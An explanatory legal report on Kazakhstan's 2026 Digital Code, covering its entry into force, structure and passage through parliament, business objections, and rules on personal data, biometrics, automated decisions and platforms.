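# Kazakhstan's Digital Code and its rules on data, platforms and AI

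## What is the Digital Code, and is it in force?

The Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan (No. 255-VIII) is a framework law on digital data, digital platforms, electronic identification, automated decisions and digital government. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 9 January 2026 (Interfax-Kazakhstan, 2026), and it has been in force since 12 July 2026. A related statute, the Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), took effect on 18 January 2026 and regulates AI systems specifically. A companion law, No. 256-VIII, adapts the country's other codes and laws to the Digital Code.

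### The date of entry into force

Some sources give 10 July instead of 12 July as the date the Code takes effect. The text, which the Republic of Kazakhstan (2026) publishes online in an unofficial English translation, contains no calendar date. Under Article 106, the Code takes effect six months after its first official publication. A post on the website of the technology park Astana Hub (2026) gives 10 January as the publication date and therefore 10 July as the effective date.

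The evidence for 12 July is better. A ministerial order implementing Article 64 of the Code came into force that day, according to EY's *New Rules on Third-Party Access to Digital Records* (2026). A ministry would very likely time such an order to start with the Code. The state newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda also gave 12 July in *Как Цифровой кодекс защищает человека в онлайн-мире* (2026), its interview with Ekaterina Smyshlyaeva, the member of parliament who led the drafting group. Counting back six months puts first publication on 11 or 12 January, depending on whether the day of publication counts, so the Astana Hub post probably has the publication date slightly wrong. The difference in start dates could matter only for something signed or done on 10 or 11 July.

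### What a code is, and which law prevails

In Kazakhstan, a code is a law that organises the rules for one large field. The 2016 Law on Legal Acts, under which parliament passed the Digital Code, ranks codes above ordinary laws and below the Constitution and constitutional laws. An ordinary law that differs from a code may apply only after parliament has amended the code.

The Digital Code also has its own precedence rule. Under Article 2(3), the Code applies where it conflicts with another law over relations in the digital environment. Article 1 defines that environment very broadly, as all the infrastructure, technologies, processes and conditions for creating, circulating, storing, transferring and using digital data and digital objects. (A "digital object" is a distinct element of the digital environment, such as a record, a program or a platform.) This definition covers nearly all modern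 commerce and administration.

The precedence rule in Article 2(3) is narrower in practice than it looks, because the Code often defers to other laws. Where it does, there is no conflict for the rule to resolve. Ratified treaties rank above the Code. Article 1(2) leaves property and other civil-law relations to civil legislation, except where the Code contains special rules. Article 16(2) lets anyone collect, process and transmit digital data "unless otherwise provided by the laws". Article 22(3) reverses the order of precedence for digital assets, so the Code's rules on digital objects apply only where the digital assets law has none.

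The Code's precedence over other laws matters where the Code has a firm rule. For instance, Article 67 requires every smart contract (an agreement that software carries out automatically) to include a dispute procedure in which a human makes the final decision. If a banking law let the software make the final decision, the Code should take precedence.

The Code puts the central government body responsible for digitalisation in charge and calls it the "authorised body". Article 14 does not name this body, but at adoption it was the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which Tokayev formed in September 2025 by reorganising the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovations and Aerospace Industry. A separate cybersecurity authority approves the list of critical digital objects, and the body responsible for strategic planning and statistics oversees platforms for trading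 data. The ministry must also consult the National Security Committee on several technical requirements.

### What the Code contains

The Code is fairly short, at 62 pages in Russian, according to the Senate of Kazakhstan's parliamentary file, *Қазақстан Республикасының Цифрлық кодексі* (2026). It has 106 articles in 19 chapters and six sections.

| Section | Articles | Number | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
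| 1. Basic provisions | 1–15 | 15 | Scope, precedence, principles, powers of state bodies |
| 2. Digital environment objects | 16–35 | 20 | Data, records, systems, platforms, data products |
| 3. Digital environment entities | 36–43 | 8 | Owners, users, personal rights, automated decisions |
| 4. Legal relations in the digital environment | 44–67 | 24 | Identification, signatures, documents, smart contracts |
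| 5. Digital public administration | 68–95 | 28 | State architecture, digital government, state IT projects |
| 6. Security and international cooperation | 96–106 | 11 | Supervision, cybersecurity, audits, final provisions |

The official announcement, *President Signs the Digital Code of Kazakhstan* (2026), lists digital human rights first among the key provisions. But 41 of the Code's 106 articles concern either the state's own digital systems (all of Section 5) or electronic signatures (Articles 49 to 61). Digital platforms in general get one article (Article 29), and so do algorithmic systems (Article 43).

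The signature chapters are the most exact part of the text. Article 49 gives an electronic digital signature the same force as a handwritten one on four conditions:

- a public key with a valid certificate confirms that the signature is authentic;
- the signer lawfully holds the matching private key;
- the use fits the information in the certificate;
- the certificate comes from an authority accredited in Kazakhstan, or from a foreign one registered with the country's "trusted third party", a system for checking signatures across borders.

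An electronic document with such a signature is equivalent to a signed paper one (Article 62). Article 47 gives one-time passwords, push notifications and face scans the lesser status of "digital verification", which expresses consent but does not guarantee a record's authenticity or integrity.

Section 5 is more administrative. Systems that perform state functions must sit on a single government platform, run by a government-appointed operator on infrastructure inside Kazakhstan. A state body planning a new system needs opinions from the ministry and the cybersecurity authority. Trial operation may last up to a year. Later modifications need no new investment proposal if they cost no more than a fifth of the original estimate. Explaining the purpose to senators on 25 December 2025, Dmitry Mun, a vice-minister at the digital ministry, said the existing procedures took nine months to a year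 and a half and that he expected the Code to make them two to three times shorter for simple systems (Senate of Kazakhstan, *Қазақстан Республикасы Парламенті Сенатының отырысы*, 2025). The most useful rule for citizens is probably Article 64(3), under which an official who can find a fact in a national register must look there and may not ask the person for a document.

Article 4 lists nine principles, and Articles 5 to 13 take them one at a time:

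1. respect for the rights, freedoms and legitimate interests of individuals;
2. security of individuals, society and the state;
3. free circulation of digital data;
4. freedom in creating, developing and using digital technologies;
5. a balance between private and public interests;
6. a digital environment that is accessible and inclusive;
7. state involvement only where it is justified and in proportion;
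8. technological neutrality, meaning that rules follow what a technology does and treat different technologies equally;
9. digital ethics and social responsibility.

Most of these are too general to decide a case on their own. The first has more force because Article 5 allows limits on rights in the digital environment only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect interests such as public order, health and the rights of others. Article 48 applies the same idea to biometric checks, which only a law can now make compulsory. Mun told the Senate that some services had given users no other way to get access.

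### What moved into the Code and what stayed outside

Article 106 repeals one law by name, the 2003 Law on Electronic Documents and Electronic Digital Signature. The Code's chapters on signatures and documents now cover that law's subject.

The Law on Informatization, previously the general statute on state information systems, was split. Mun told the Senate that its main part was going into the Code, while its security provisions would become Kazakhstan's first separate law on cybersecurity. The companion law made this change, which is why Article 106 does not mention it. The Code keeps the definition of cybersecurity and the basic duty of owners to protect their digital objects, but the measures they must take are in the Law on Cybersecurity. The new law was already in use by late July, when another vice-minister, Doszhan Musaliev, described yearly security audits for the owners of critical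 digital objects in Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Новеллы, которые нас защитят* (2026).

Several fields kept their own laws, some of which the Code names and some of which it only alludes to.

| Field | Where the main rules are now |
|---|---|
| Electronic documents and signatures | The Code, Articles 49–62 |
| Digital government and state IT systems | The Code, Section 5 |
| Cybersecurity | Law on Cybersecurity, formerly part of the Law on Informatization |
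| Artificial intelligence | AI Law of 2025, with general rights in Article 43 of the Code |
| Personal data | Law on Personal Data and Their Protection of 2013, with general rights in Articles 37 and 41 of the Code |
| Digital assets | Law on Digital Assets |
| Online platforms | Law on Online Platforms and Online Advertising of 2023, with general rules in Article 29 of the Code |
| Access to government information | Law on Access to Information |

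A business that reads only the Code will therefore miss much of the law that applies to it. For example, Article 29(3) leaves the activities on a platform and the requirements for its users to "industry-specific legislation".

### The companion law and the penalties

Law No. 256-VIII, signed on the same day as the Code, fits the Code into the rest of the legal system. Senator Lazzat Rysbekova, presenting the package, told the Senate that it amends 11 codes and 121 laws. Its Russian text is 120 pages, almost twice as long as the Code, according to the Senate of Kazakhstan's parliamentary file, *Қазақстан Республикасының кейбір заңнамалық актілеріне цифрландыру, көлік және кәсіпкерлік мәселелері бойынша өзгерістер* (2026).

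Much of it replaces terms. For example, a footnote at the top of the English version of the Budget Code (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025) lists the replacements: "information system" becomes "digital system", "information security" becomes "cybersecurity", and legislation on information technology becomes "digital legislation". These changes take effect after the same six-month period as the Code.

Other parts make substantive changes, some of them on non-digital matters. Rysbekova mentioned duties on telecom operators to install anti-fraud systems and block unauthorised traffic, digital monitoring of state support for business, and a new organisation to investigate aviation accidents. The law's full title covers transport and entrepreneurship as well as digitalisation, so the figure of 132 amended acts overstates how much the Code alone changed Kazakh law.

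Penalties are in a third statute. The Digital Code sets no fines, and its Article 105 refers to liability under other laws. The Republic of Kazakhstan (2026) amended its Code on Administrative Offences separately, through Law No. 257-VIII, also of 9 January. Rysbekova described most of those amendments as bringing the offences into line with the new terminology. She singled out new liability for employers who fail to enter employment contracts in the state register, or who enter them late or inaccurately.

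### Where things stand in December 2026

The Code has been in force for almost five months, and much of its practical effect depends on ministerial orders. Article 64(4), for example, is a single sentence that lets third parties consult a person's official records through the government's digital documents service, with that person's consent and under a procedure that the ministry sets. The order of 25 June 2026, No. 352/НҚ, sets out that procedure. According to EY, a company needs valid consent under the personal data law, a technical connection to the government's mobile application and a full set of data-protection measures. The person must also confirm each request, even if the company already has their consent on file, by generating a six-digit or QR code that expires within a minute or by passing on a one-time password triggered by the request. The person gets a text message for each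 request.

(The English translation of the Code causes a small difficulty here. It uses "digital data" in Article 64 for what EY calls "digital records", although Article 16 has already defined "digital data" far more broadly. Where wording matters, the Russian text is the one to check.)

Revised requirements for protecting personal data also took effect on 12 July, though they belong to the personal data law, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026). Order No. 522/НҚ, which covers issuing, storing and revoking signature certificates, is dated 28 August and took effect on 11 September, two months after the Code, according to *The New Rules for Issuance, Storage and Revocation of Public Key Certificates* (2026). Smyshlyaeva told Kazakhstanskaya Pravda in July that the necessary by-laws for data products, which are processed datasets that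 owners can trade, were ready and that the first medical and statistical projects were appearing. Some parts of the Code have little effect without such orders. For example, Article 35 creates a form of shared ownership called a "digital condominium" but leaves its creation, operation, accounting and termination to the ministry.

Parliament has since passed Law No. 326-VIII of 24 June 2026, which covers digitalisation, personal data, road traffic and advanced transport technology. It began as a bill on road safety and driver training, according to the earlier title in the Senate of Kazakhstan's parliamentary file, *Қазақстан Республикасының кейбір заңнамалық актілеріне цифрландыру, дербес деректерді қорғау, жол жүрісі және* (2026). A review on Astana Hub places its main data provisions chiefly in paragraph 37, which amends the 2013 personal data law, not the Code. Baker McKenzie dates most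 of them to 25 August. But the law amends several dozen acts, so it may also make a smaller change to the Code elsewhere. A lawyer relying on the exact wording of an article should use a Russian text dated after August.

Voters approved a new Constitution in a referendum on 15 March 2026, and it replaced the 1995 Constitution on 1 July (Basenova, 2026, *Новая Конституция Республики Казахстан официально вступила в силу*). It contains a right to the protection of personal data, which Kazakhstanskaya Pravda describes as the first such right at constitutional level. Smyshlyaeva said in the same interview that the Constitution and the Code set the top-level rules and that sectoral laws and by-laws supply the mechanisms.

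The new right ranks above all of those laws, including the Code, which parliament wrote before the right existed. One likely source of conflict is Article 41, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data unless keeping it is necessary for the "performance of state functions and provision of public services". That exception is wide enough to cover most of what the state holds about anyone, and a court may have to decide whether it is too wide.

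## How did the draft become law, and what changed on the way?

President Tokayev signed the Code only 58 days after its first reading in the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament. Drafting had begun well before that reading, and an early version differed a lot from the adopted text.

### Origins and authorship

It is unclear when anyone first proposed a digital code, or when the government first published a text for comment. An undated draft in Kazakh on the Mazhilis's website probably dates from 2023 or later, because it refers to legislation on online platforms and online advertising, a field that got its own law only in 2023. The draft was still some way from finished, since its article on disputes in the digital environment deals with disputes over the right to use subsoil, a passage presumably copied from mining legislation.

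The Code was mainly meant to solve the state's own difficulty in building digital systems. According to the Senate's transcript, Dmitry Mun, the vice-minister who defended the bill there, said that ten years of "patchwork" digital laws had left state bodies with a backlog of problems, and that the Code put the solutions into a single architecture. Article 6 of the early draft had similar aims, calling for fewer administrative steps, an end to paper documents and a complete ban on asking people for data that the digital government already holds.

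Accounts of the Code usually name the digital ministry as its developer, while Senator Lazzat Rysbekova, presenting the Code and its two accompanying bills, told the Senate that members of parliament had initiated all three to carry out the president's instructions. Both descriptions are probably right. A member of parliament, Ekaterina Smyshlyaeva, led the drafting group, and the bills formally came from parliament, but the ministry answered for their content. Six senators put questions to the ministry on 25 December, and Mun answered them all for the ministry, referring to principles that "we" had put into the Code. He added that the drafters had discussed all the rules with business and with the vice-ministers in charge of digital matters across the government.

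### The passage through parliament

Tokayev announced in his annual address of 8 September 2025 that adoption of the Code would be accelerated, according to *The Republic of Kazakhstan is preparing to establish the Ministry*, a note by the law firm REVERA. A month later, in *Speech by President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at the Digital Bridge 2025 International Forum* (Tokayev, 2025), he warned that the Code "cannot be adopted hastily" and called it a responsible and complex task. He said parliament had held hearings with experts and officials for that reason, but in the same passage he also said that measures were under way to adopt the Code promptly.

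The warning slowed the process little, if at all. On 13 October the speaker of the Mazhilis, Yerlan Koshanov, told Tokayev that the house would pass the Code, a construction code and a banking law by the end of the year. The house was then considering 77 bills, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Majilis adopts and submits 15 laws to Senate* (2025).

The remaining steps were as follows:

| Date | Step |
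|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | The Mazhilis approves the draft in first reading |
| 3 December 2025 | The Mazhilis adopts the Code and sends it to the Senate |
| 25 December 2025 | The Senate approves it in first and second reading |
| 9 January 2026 | Tokayev signs it, together with the companion law and the amendments on administrative offences |

The Senate gave the Code two readings in one day, which seems to be normal practice rather than a sign of haste. At the same sitting, senators voted to give a bill on attacks against medical workers its second reading that day too. The Senate had had the Code for 22 days, and Rysbekova reported that none of its standing committees had objected to the concept. After the questions, only one senator spoke in the first-reading debate, in support of the bills. Kazakhstan Today reported the approval the same day in *Digital Code submitted for President's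 signature* (2025), and Kupbayeva later reported the signing of all three laws in *Kazakhstan signs Digital Code*.

The Senate probably did not change the Code. Its file on the companion law lists a further Mazhilis resolution, dated 29 December, which suggests that the Senate amended that bill and the Mazhilis then had to agree. The file on the Code lists no such step. If the Senate left the Code unchanged, any late changes date from between 12 November and 3 December.

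The companion bill grew during the same three weeks. Until 3 December its title mentioned only digitalisation, and the Mazhilis added transport and entrepreneurship when it adopted the bill. The opening of an early draft mostly replaces terms, for example "electronic government" with "digital government" and "electronic signature" with "digital signature". The drafters later dropped some of these changes, and the adopted Code went back to "electronic digital signature" and "electronic document".

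### From 48 articles to 106

The early draft had 48 articles in ten chapters, fewer than half the number of articles now in the Code. Much of the added material came from existing law. The draft left the accreditation and work of certification authorities to a separate statute on digital documents and signatures, but the adopted Code covers them itself. The provisions on digital government also grew from a few articles to a whole section.

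Other changes affected people's rights more directly. The right-hand column below follows the English translation that the Republic of Kazakhstan publishes.

| Matter | Early draft | Adopted Code |
|---|---|---|
| Records held by the state | Rights to records that state bodies create or receive belong to the state | The state gains no ownership of personal data in records given to it, unless a law expressly says so (Article 21) |
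| Deletion of personal data | On request, for data that the person supplied voluntarily | On request, however the data were obtained, but with six listed exceptions (Article 41) |
| Automated decisions | Anyone whose interests a decision affects may demand a review by a human | Review only in the cases and manner that legislation sets (Article 43) |
| One-time codes and passwords | May count as signature tools if the parties agree and a law allows it | Never an electronic digital signature (Article 47) |
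| Liability of an owner | For any loss from unlawful use of the digital object | For harm from the owner's own unlawful acts or omissions, as far as laws provide (Article 38) |
| People outside the digital system | Protects the constitutional rights of those who cannot or do not wish to use digital technology | Another form of identification where digital identification is not possible (Article 40) |
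| Decentralised autonomous organisations (groups run by smart contracts without central management) | Limited legal capacity and the option of a joint bank account | Not named among the entities in Article 36 |

Individuals clearly gain from the change on state records. They lose from the change on automated decisions, because the draft gave them a right they could have used directly, and the Code makes that right depend on other legislation. The change in the second-to-last row is also a loss for people who could use digital identification but would rather not. Their only protection now is the general rule in Article 40(2) that nobody may be forced to identify themselves digitally unless a law requires it, and Parliament can pass such a law at any time.

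### The American Chamber of Commerce's objections

Six days after the first reading, the American Chamber of Commerce in Kazakhstan (2025) set out its objections to the draft in *Проект Цифрового кодекса Республики Казахстан*. It welcomed several improvements on an earlier published version, including clearer definitions and a risk-based approach to private critical infrastructure. But it thought the remaining rules would force global companies to build separate versions of their products for Kazakhstan.

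The chamber's first complaint was about a requirement to store and process "national digital objects" only in Kazakhstan, and a ban on storing or processing biometric data, including digital images of faces, abroad. The chamber expected foreign platforms to respond by either paying for local infrastructure or switching off standard features for Kazakh users. It also thought the rules could limit the use of global cloud services by state bodies and state-owned companies.

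Parliament kept part of this. Under Section 5 of the Code, systems that perform state functions must still run on infrastructure inside Kazakhstan. But neither Article 34, on national digital objects, nor Article 48, on biometric authentication, sets a rule on where data must be stored. Article 48 places biometric data used for authentication under the personal data law, as personal data, so a storage rule for biometrics may still exist outside the Code. The chamber noted that several laws already contained localisation requirements, and the absence of a new ban does not free companies from them.

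A proposed amendment to Article 24 would have given platform owners three hours to report a leak of biometric data to the authorities. The chamber called this practically impossible and gave 72 hours as the international standard. The drafters seem to have dropped the deadline. Article 24 now deals with digital resources in general, and neither it nor Article 48 sets a time limit for reporting leaks.

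Article 17, however, imposes a related duty. If a leak makes data available to an unlimited number of people, the data must be taken down immediately, with notice to the cybersecurity authority and the National Security Committee. This duty is wider than the amendment in that it covers all kinds of data. A precise reporting deadline would now fit better in the Law on Cybersecurity or the personal data law, and a company should check both.

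The November text required developers to register digital models and to make AI "documentable". The chamber did not know what "documentable" meant and feared that companies might have to reveal intellectual property. It also counted the right to human review among the costs.

Article 43, on algorithmic systems, has no registration duty and does not use the term. It also addresses the worry about intellectual property fairly directly, since a person may ask for the main factors behind a fully automated decision, but the explanation need not disclose algorithms, source code or protected secrets. Human review stayed in a weaker form. The closest provision to registration is Article 20, under which the ministry records digital objects in a classifier. This could be a simple list of types or something closer to a register, depending on how the ministry runs it. Duties on model developers fit more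 naturally in the AI Law, which Tokayev signed on 17 November, the day before the date of the chamber's brief.

**Liability and state power over AI.** The chamber thought the draft could lead to strict liability (liability without fault) for the "consequences of the functioning" of AI. It also objected to giving the state broad power to restrict AI on the grounds of "threats". Parliament softened both provisions. Article 38 ties an owner's liability to unlawful conduct. Article 20 allows the state to suspend a digital object or limit access to it only where a law provides for this, and only as far as necessary to protect interests such as public order and health.

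The Senate debate supports this reading. Senator Galiaskar Sarybayev complained that the Code had no special liability for harm from system failures, automated decisions or errors. This was nearly the opposite of the chamber's complaint. He also asked why operators of government systems had no direct duty to detect and remove digital threats. Mun replied that the Code made owners responsible for cybersecurity and that the detail was in the Law on Cybersecurity and in by-laws. His reply did not really address the harm that an automated decision can cause even when the system is secure.

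**Regulatory impact analysis.** The chamber wanted a formal study, under the Entrepreneurial Code, of what the new rules would cost and whether companies could technically comply. It asked for this before adoption, and the Mazhilis adopted the Digital Code 15 days later, which hardly left time for a proper study. When a senator asked on 25 December how the government would keep the Digital Code from adding to companies' costs, Mun cited the discussions with business and did not mention a study.

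Two senators asked for something similar for the state's own systems. Bekbol Orynbasarov asked whether the ministry would require assessments of how government algorithms affect rights and competition, and Olga Bulavkina asked about an independent human-rights audit. Mun pointed to the ministry's existing review of new systems and to a new audit of how well systems work for their users. The ministry runs the review itself, so the review is not independent.

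The chamber also worried about a proposal by a member of parliament, Aimagambetov, to bar private companies from state systems altogether. Parliament did not adopt it. Article 25 allows the state to use private infrastructure for its systems, and Article 64 lets third parties consult official records with a person's consent. The chamber's other concern was that complex requirements would not be phased in. The Code took effect six months after publication, which gave companies some time, though probably less than the chamber had in mind for AI.

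REVERA's *Digital Code in Kazakhstan* highlighted another rule in the first-reading text, which would have given marketplaces and other platforms specific legal liability to customers. Article 29 does not include this rule, so any such liability would have to come from other laws.

Most of the rules on biometrics and AI that the chamber disliked are missing from the early draft as well. That draft had no ban on storing biometrics abroad, no three-hour deadline and no registration of models. It seems that these rules were added or proposed before mid-November, and that the Mazhilis then removed them or moved them to other laws. Business pressure is a likely reason, though the ministry may also have preferred to put technical duties in by-laws, which it can change more easily.

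### Does the Code reach outside Kazakhstan?

The chamber listed the removal of a rule on extraterritoriality among the improvements. This is true at least of the named principle, since the "extraterritoriality" of relations in the digital environment was one of the early draft's ten principles but is not among the nine in the adopted Article 4.

But the idea is still in Article 1(1), which defines the digital environment to include data and digital objects "regardless of the territory of their placement or registration of rights", if they have a bearing on relations under the Code. The first article of the early draft had no such wording. So the drafters removed a vague principle and, then or later, put a territorial rule into the definition that decides what the whole Code covers. This is arguably worse for a foreign company, since a court can apply a definition more easily than a principle.

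Article 1(3) suggests a narrower reading, because it gives foreign persons the same rights and duties as local ones when they create, store, transfer or use data and digital objects "in the territory" of Kazakhstan. One way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to require some activity in Kazakhstan, wherever the servers are. On that reading, the Code would cover an online shop with all its servers in Germany when it sells to customers in Almaty, but not a German shop with no customers in Kazakhstan.

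The Code's reach is less clear when a company has no presence or customers in Kazakhstan but processes data about people who live there. Article 1(1) could cover this, but Article 1(3) might not. The answer depends on a few words, so settling it requires the Russian text. Either way, the chamber's statement is not a safe basis for assuming that the Code does not apply outside Kazakhstan.

### Does the Code add burdens for business?

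On 25 December, Senator Alisher Satvaldiyev listed new work he expected for companies, such as keeping account of digital objects and dealing with registers, and asked Mun what would prevent overregulation. Mun answered that the Code contained nothing conceptually new that could make business harder. He said it placed more responsibility on the state, and that the only change for companies creating digital products was stricter cybersecurity.

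This describes the Code mostly fairly, especially now that the articles on biometrics and algorithms omit the rules the chamber feared most. But it is somewhat too generous, even by Mun's own account. He noted in the same answer that some companies had made biometrics the only way to use a service, and they must now offer an alternative unless a law says otherwise. He later told Bulavkina that companies would have 15 days to act on a person's request to delete their data or stop using it, but Article 41 sets no such deadline and leaves the procedure to the personal data law.

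Mun was also speaking about only one of the three laws before the Senate. For a telecom operator that has to install an anti-fraud system under the companion law, it makes little difference that the duty is outside the Code. The exception for cybersecurity could also be large. Mun told senators that the government planned to make encryption compulsory for all sensitive and personal data, including data inside the systems, so that administrators and developers would have fewer chances to leak it. He did not say whether this would apply to private systems.

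## What does the Code require of those who hold data or run platforms?

The Code sets general rules on holding and sharing data, but few precise duties. Most deadlines and technical requirements are in the 2013 personal data law, which parliament amended at least twice between November 2025 and June 2026. Article numbers for that law follow the Russian text of 18 January 2026, available on the website of ENPF, the national pension fund. The June amendments may have changed some of the wording.

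### Free circulation and consent

Article 7 of the Code guarantees the freedom to search for, create, transmit, store and use digital data, within limits set by law. Together with Article 16(2), this means a company needs no permission to hold weather readings, machine logs or price lists, and an official who objects must cite a law.

Under Article 37(3), a company may process or transfer personal data only with the person's consent or where a law expressly allows it. The exceptions in Article 9 of the personal data law mostly help public bodies such as courts, tax authorities and the military register, along with journalists and researchers. Unlike EU law, Article 9 has no general exception for a company's legitimate interests, so a private company will usually need consent. The consent must include the company's name, a list of the data, the period for which the consent is valid and whether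 the data may go to third parties or abroad.

Since January, Article 7(11) of the personal data law has also banned building databases by extracting personal data from public sources for unrelated purposes. Since 25 August, publishing information about oneself has not automatically counted as consent to its further processing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026).

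The definition of personal data changed on 11 July. Morgan Lewis says the new definition centres on identifiers, so information that did not count before may count now when someone uses it with an identifier. Baker McKenzie lists four identifiers: a person's full name, individual identification number, facial image and facial biometric template. The list does not include phone numbers or email addresses, so it is unclear whether a purchase history tied only to a phone number is still personal data. A cautious company would assume that it is.

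### Deletion, anonymisation and restriction

Under Article 41 of the Code, a person may ask a company to delete their personal data, to anonymise them (so that nobody can tell whose they are) or to restrict their processing. It does not matter how the company got the data. The request fails if keeping the data is necessary for:

1. protecting the life, health, rights or legitimate interests of third parties;
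2. investigating offences;
3. administering justice or enforcing final court rulings;
4. safeguarding a public interest that a law expressly establishes;
5. state statistics or scientific research, provided the data are anonymous;
6. performing state functions and providing public services.

Private companies will probably rely most on the first exception, which could cover the interests of a seller, an insurer or another customer, but does not cover the company's own. The sixth gives the state a broad exception.

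Under Article 41(3), a company keeps data for the fixed period that legislation requires, but on request it must restrict access to the data and stop using them, except to obey a court order, meet obligations under a law or an agreement, or maintain an archive.

The 15-day deadline that Vice-Minister Mun mentioned to the Senate is not in the Code. He probably meant Article 8(7) of the personal data law, which gives a company 15 working days to stop processing a person's data after they withdraw consent. If the company believes it may continue, it must send a refusal with reasons within the same period. Under Article 8(2), a person cannot withdraw consent while an obligation is unfulfilled, but the article does not specify whose obligation.

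A much shorter deadline applies to unlawful processing. Under Article 25(2), a company has one working day to block data when it has information about a violation, and one working day to destroy the data once the violation is confirmed. The one-day limit also covers "other cases" in which legislation requires destruction, and a valid request under Article 41 of the Code could be one. One way to reconcile the two periods is to give the company up to 15 working days to decide on the request, and one more to erase the data if it has no ground for refusal.

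According to Astana Hub, the June amendments define deletion as removal with no possibility of recovery. This definition suggests that backups must be deleted too. Astana Hub also notes that a company may refuse deletion on the grounds in Article 41(4) of the Code.

### Biometrics

Only a law can make biometric authentication compulsory (Article 48(3)), so a gym or delivery app that wants customers to scan their faces must offer another way to verify their identity, unless a law requires the scan. Article 48 does not apply to intelligence work, criminal investigation or the protection of guarded persons and sites. In public places, Article 7(12) of the personal data law limits biometric identification to purposes such as public order and health, unless the person consents.

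Article 48(6) lets the financial regulator and the National Bank set the procedure for biometric authentication in finance, including "cases of mandatory use". If that phrase allows them to decide when a customer must submit to a face scan, it weakens the rule that only a law can require one. But the phrase may refer only to banks' use of the national biometric system, and the Russian text should show which reading is correct.

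The new data protection rules, which took effect on the same day as the Code, raise a similar problem. According to Baker McKenzie, they require biometric authentication for databases with more than 100,000 records of restricted-access personal data, which include biometric and health data. But the digital ministry approves these rules, and a ministerial order is not a law. Unless a law also provides for the check, a user who refuses a face scan seems to have a good argument under Article 48(3).

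The drafters dropped a proposed ban on storing biometric data abroad, but Article 12(2) of the personal data law still requires companies to store all personal data in a database inside Kazakhstan. Companies seem to be allowed to keep a copy abroad, because a 2024 letter from the ministry's information security committee discusses keeping the local database as up to date as a foreign one. A separate rule, Article 16, allows companies to send data abroad if the receiving country protects personal data, and otherwise mainly with the person's consent.

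### Duties that depend on size

The June amendments sort everyone who processes personal data into three classes by the number of people the data cover: small (up to 10,000), medium (up to 500,000) and large. Holding restricted-access data moves a company up one class. In Astana Hub's example, a database with biometric data on 8,000 people counts as medium. By the same rule, a clinic with health records on 12,000 patients counts as large.

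Large companies must notify the ministry when they start and stop processing personal data. The notice includes details of the protection measures, the location of the database and any transfers abroad, and the ministry enters it in a register. Morgan Lewis calls this new requirement burdensome for business.

Mun had told senators that compulsory encryption was planned, without saying whether it would apply to private systems. It now largely does. Baker McKenzie reports that the rules of 12 July require anyone processing restricted-access data to store it with cryptographic protection and send it over secure or encrypted channels. Under Article 25(2) of the personal data law, companies must also report a breach to the authorities within one working day of discovering it. This deadline is usually shorter than the 72 hours that the American Chamber of Commerce called the international standard.

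### What the state may do with data

Article 16(3) requires state bodies, state legal entities and the quasi-public sector (state-owned companies and similar bodies) to give the government-appointed operator of the state's digital systems access to their data for analytics. Only the security and intelligence services ("special state bodies") are exempt.

Under Article 82(6), the state may use records on the digital government platform to digitalise its own work, and the platform's operator may analyse them, without the consent of the records' owners or of those who hold the data. By contrast, a private company needs a person's consent to consult their official records through the digital documents service, according to EY.

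The provision may be narrower than it looks, because the "owner" of a record in a ministry's system is often the ministry. Its main effect could be to stop one state body from refusing to share with another. Article 82(6) also requires compliance with the personal data law, and Article 17(2) of that law requires anonymisation when state bodies use personal data for analytics. But the operator anonymises the data itself unless the supplying body has already done so. The operator can therefore see identifiable data first, and people have to trust it to anonymise them properly.

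The Code's main check on access to citizens' data is a logging requirement in Article 77. Whenever a system requests a citizen's data from the digital government's systems, it must record the request and send the record to a section of that citizen's account on the government portal. Ekaterina Smyshlyaeva, who led the drafting group, told Kazakhstanskaya Pravda that people should understand who consulted their data, when and on what basis.

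Article 77 does not quite guarantee this. It requires a log of data use but does not mention the legal basis, and it leaves the detailed requirements to the ministry. The log is for citizens, so a foreign resident may not get one. It is also unclear whether the operator "requests" data when it analyses records already on its own platform. If this analysis does not count as a request, the log would omit the kind of use for which the Code no longer requires owners' consent.

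### Who answers when a state system fails?

Senator Sarybayev asked why operators of state systems had no direct duty to detect and remove digital threats, and why the Code set no minimum standard of response and no liability for failing to respond. He also asked how the law would protect citizens harmed before anyone had officially identified a threat.

According to the Senate's transcript, Mun cited the Law on Cybersecurity and by-laws, and described monitoring carried out with the State Technical Service of the National Security Committee. The systems register even a download to a flash drive and alert the services that carry out inspections.

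Mun's answer on detection is reasonable, but he did not explain how a harmed citizen would get compensation. Article 38 of the Code makes an owner liable for unlawful acts or omissions to the extent that other laws provide, and Article 24 of the personal data law includes a right to compensation for material and moral harm. Someone whose benefits stop because of a software error would still have to show that the responsible body had broken a rule, which is difficult without access to the system.

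State bodies and companies alike must report a personal data breach within one day. Under Article 74 of the Code, once the data protection authority has given the operator the information, the operator notifies the people affected through their portal account, the government's mobile app or a text message. The ministry has kept a register of breaches since 25 August.

### Platforms

Article 29 defines a digital platform broadly, as a digital object that gives access to services, data or goods and lets their providers and users deal with each other. It distinguishes ordinary users, who search, order or buy for purposes unrelated to earning income, from business users, who sell or otherwise earn money on the platform. The article does not give the two groups different rights, so the distinction matters only where another law uses it.

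The article's one general duty for platform owners is to make the terms of use in the user agreement transparent. Owners must also meet any tax duties they have under the Tax Code. Article 29(4) requires rules for platforms to be proportionate to what a platform does, how far it affects the rights of an indefinite number of people, and how much control it has over data, goods and services. This is mainly an instruction to rule-makers. It imposes no duties on platforms itself, but it could justify heavier duties for a large marketplace than for a local notice board.

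General duties in other articles also apply to platforms. Article 38 requires owners to respect the rights of third parties and prevent unauthorised access. Article 39 gives users a right to accurate information about a digital object's characteristics and risks, and a right to protect themselves against unlawful restriction of access. If a marketplace blocks a seller's account, the seller could try to rely on the second right, though Article 39 does not define when a restriction is unlawful.

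The 2023 Law on Online Platforms and Online Advertising has more specific rules than the Code but applies to a narrower group. As adopted, it covers social networks, messengers and other services where users post or share content through an account, and it excludes e-commerce and financial services. An ordinary marketplace is therefore probably not an online platform under this law, although it is a digital platform under the Code. Among other rules, advertisements must be labelled, and platforms with more than 100,000 daily users in Kazakhstan must appoint a legal representative. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Kazakhstan* also lists the law among those with personal data requirements.

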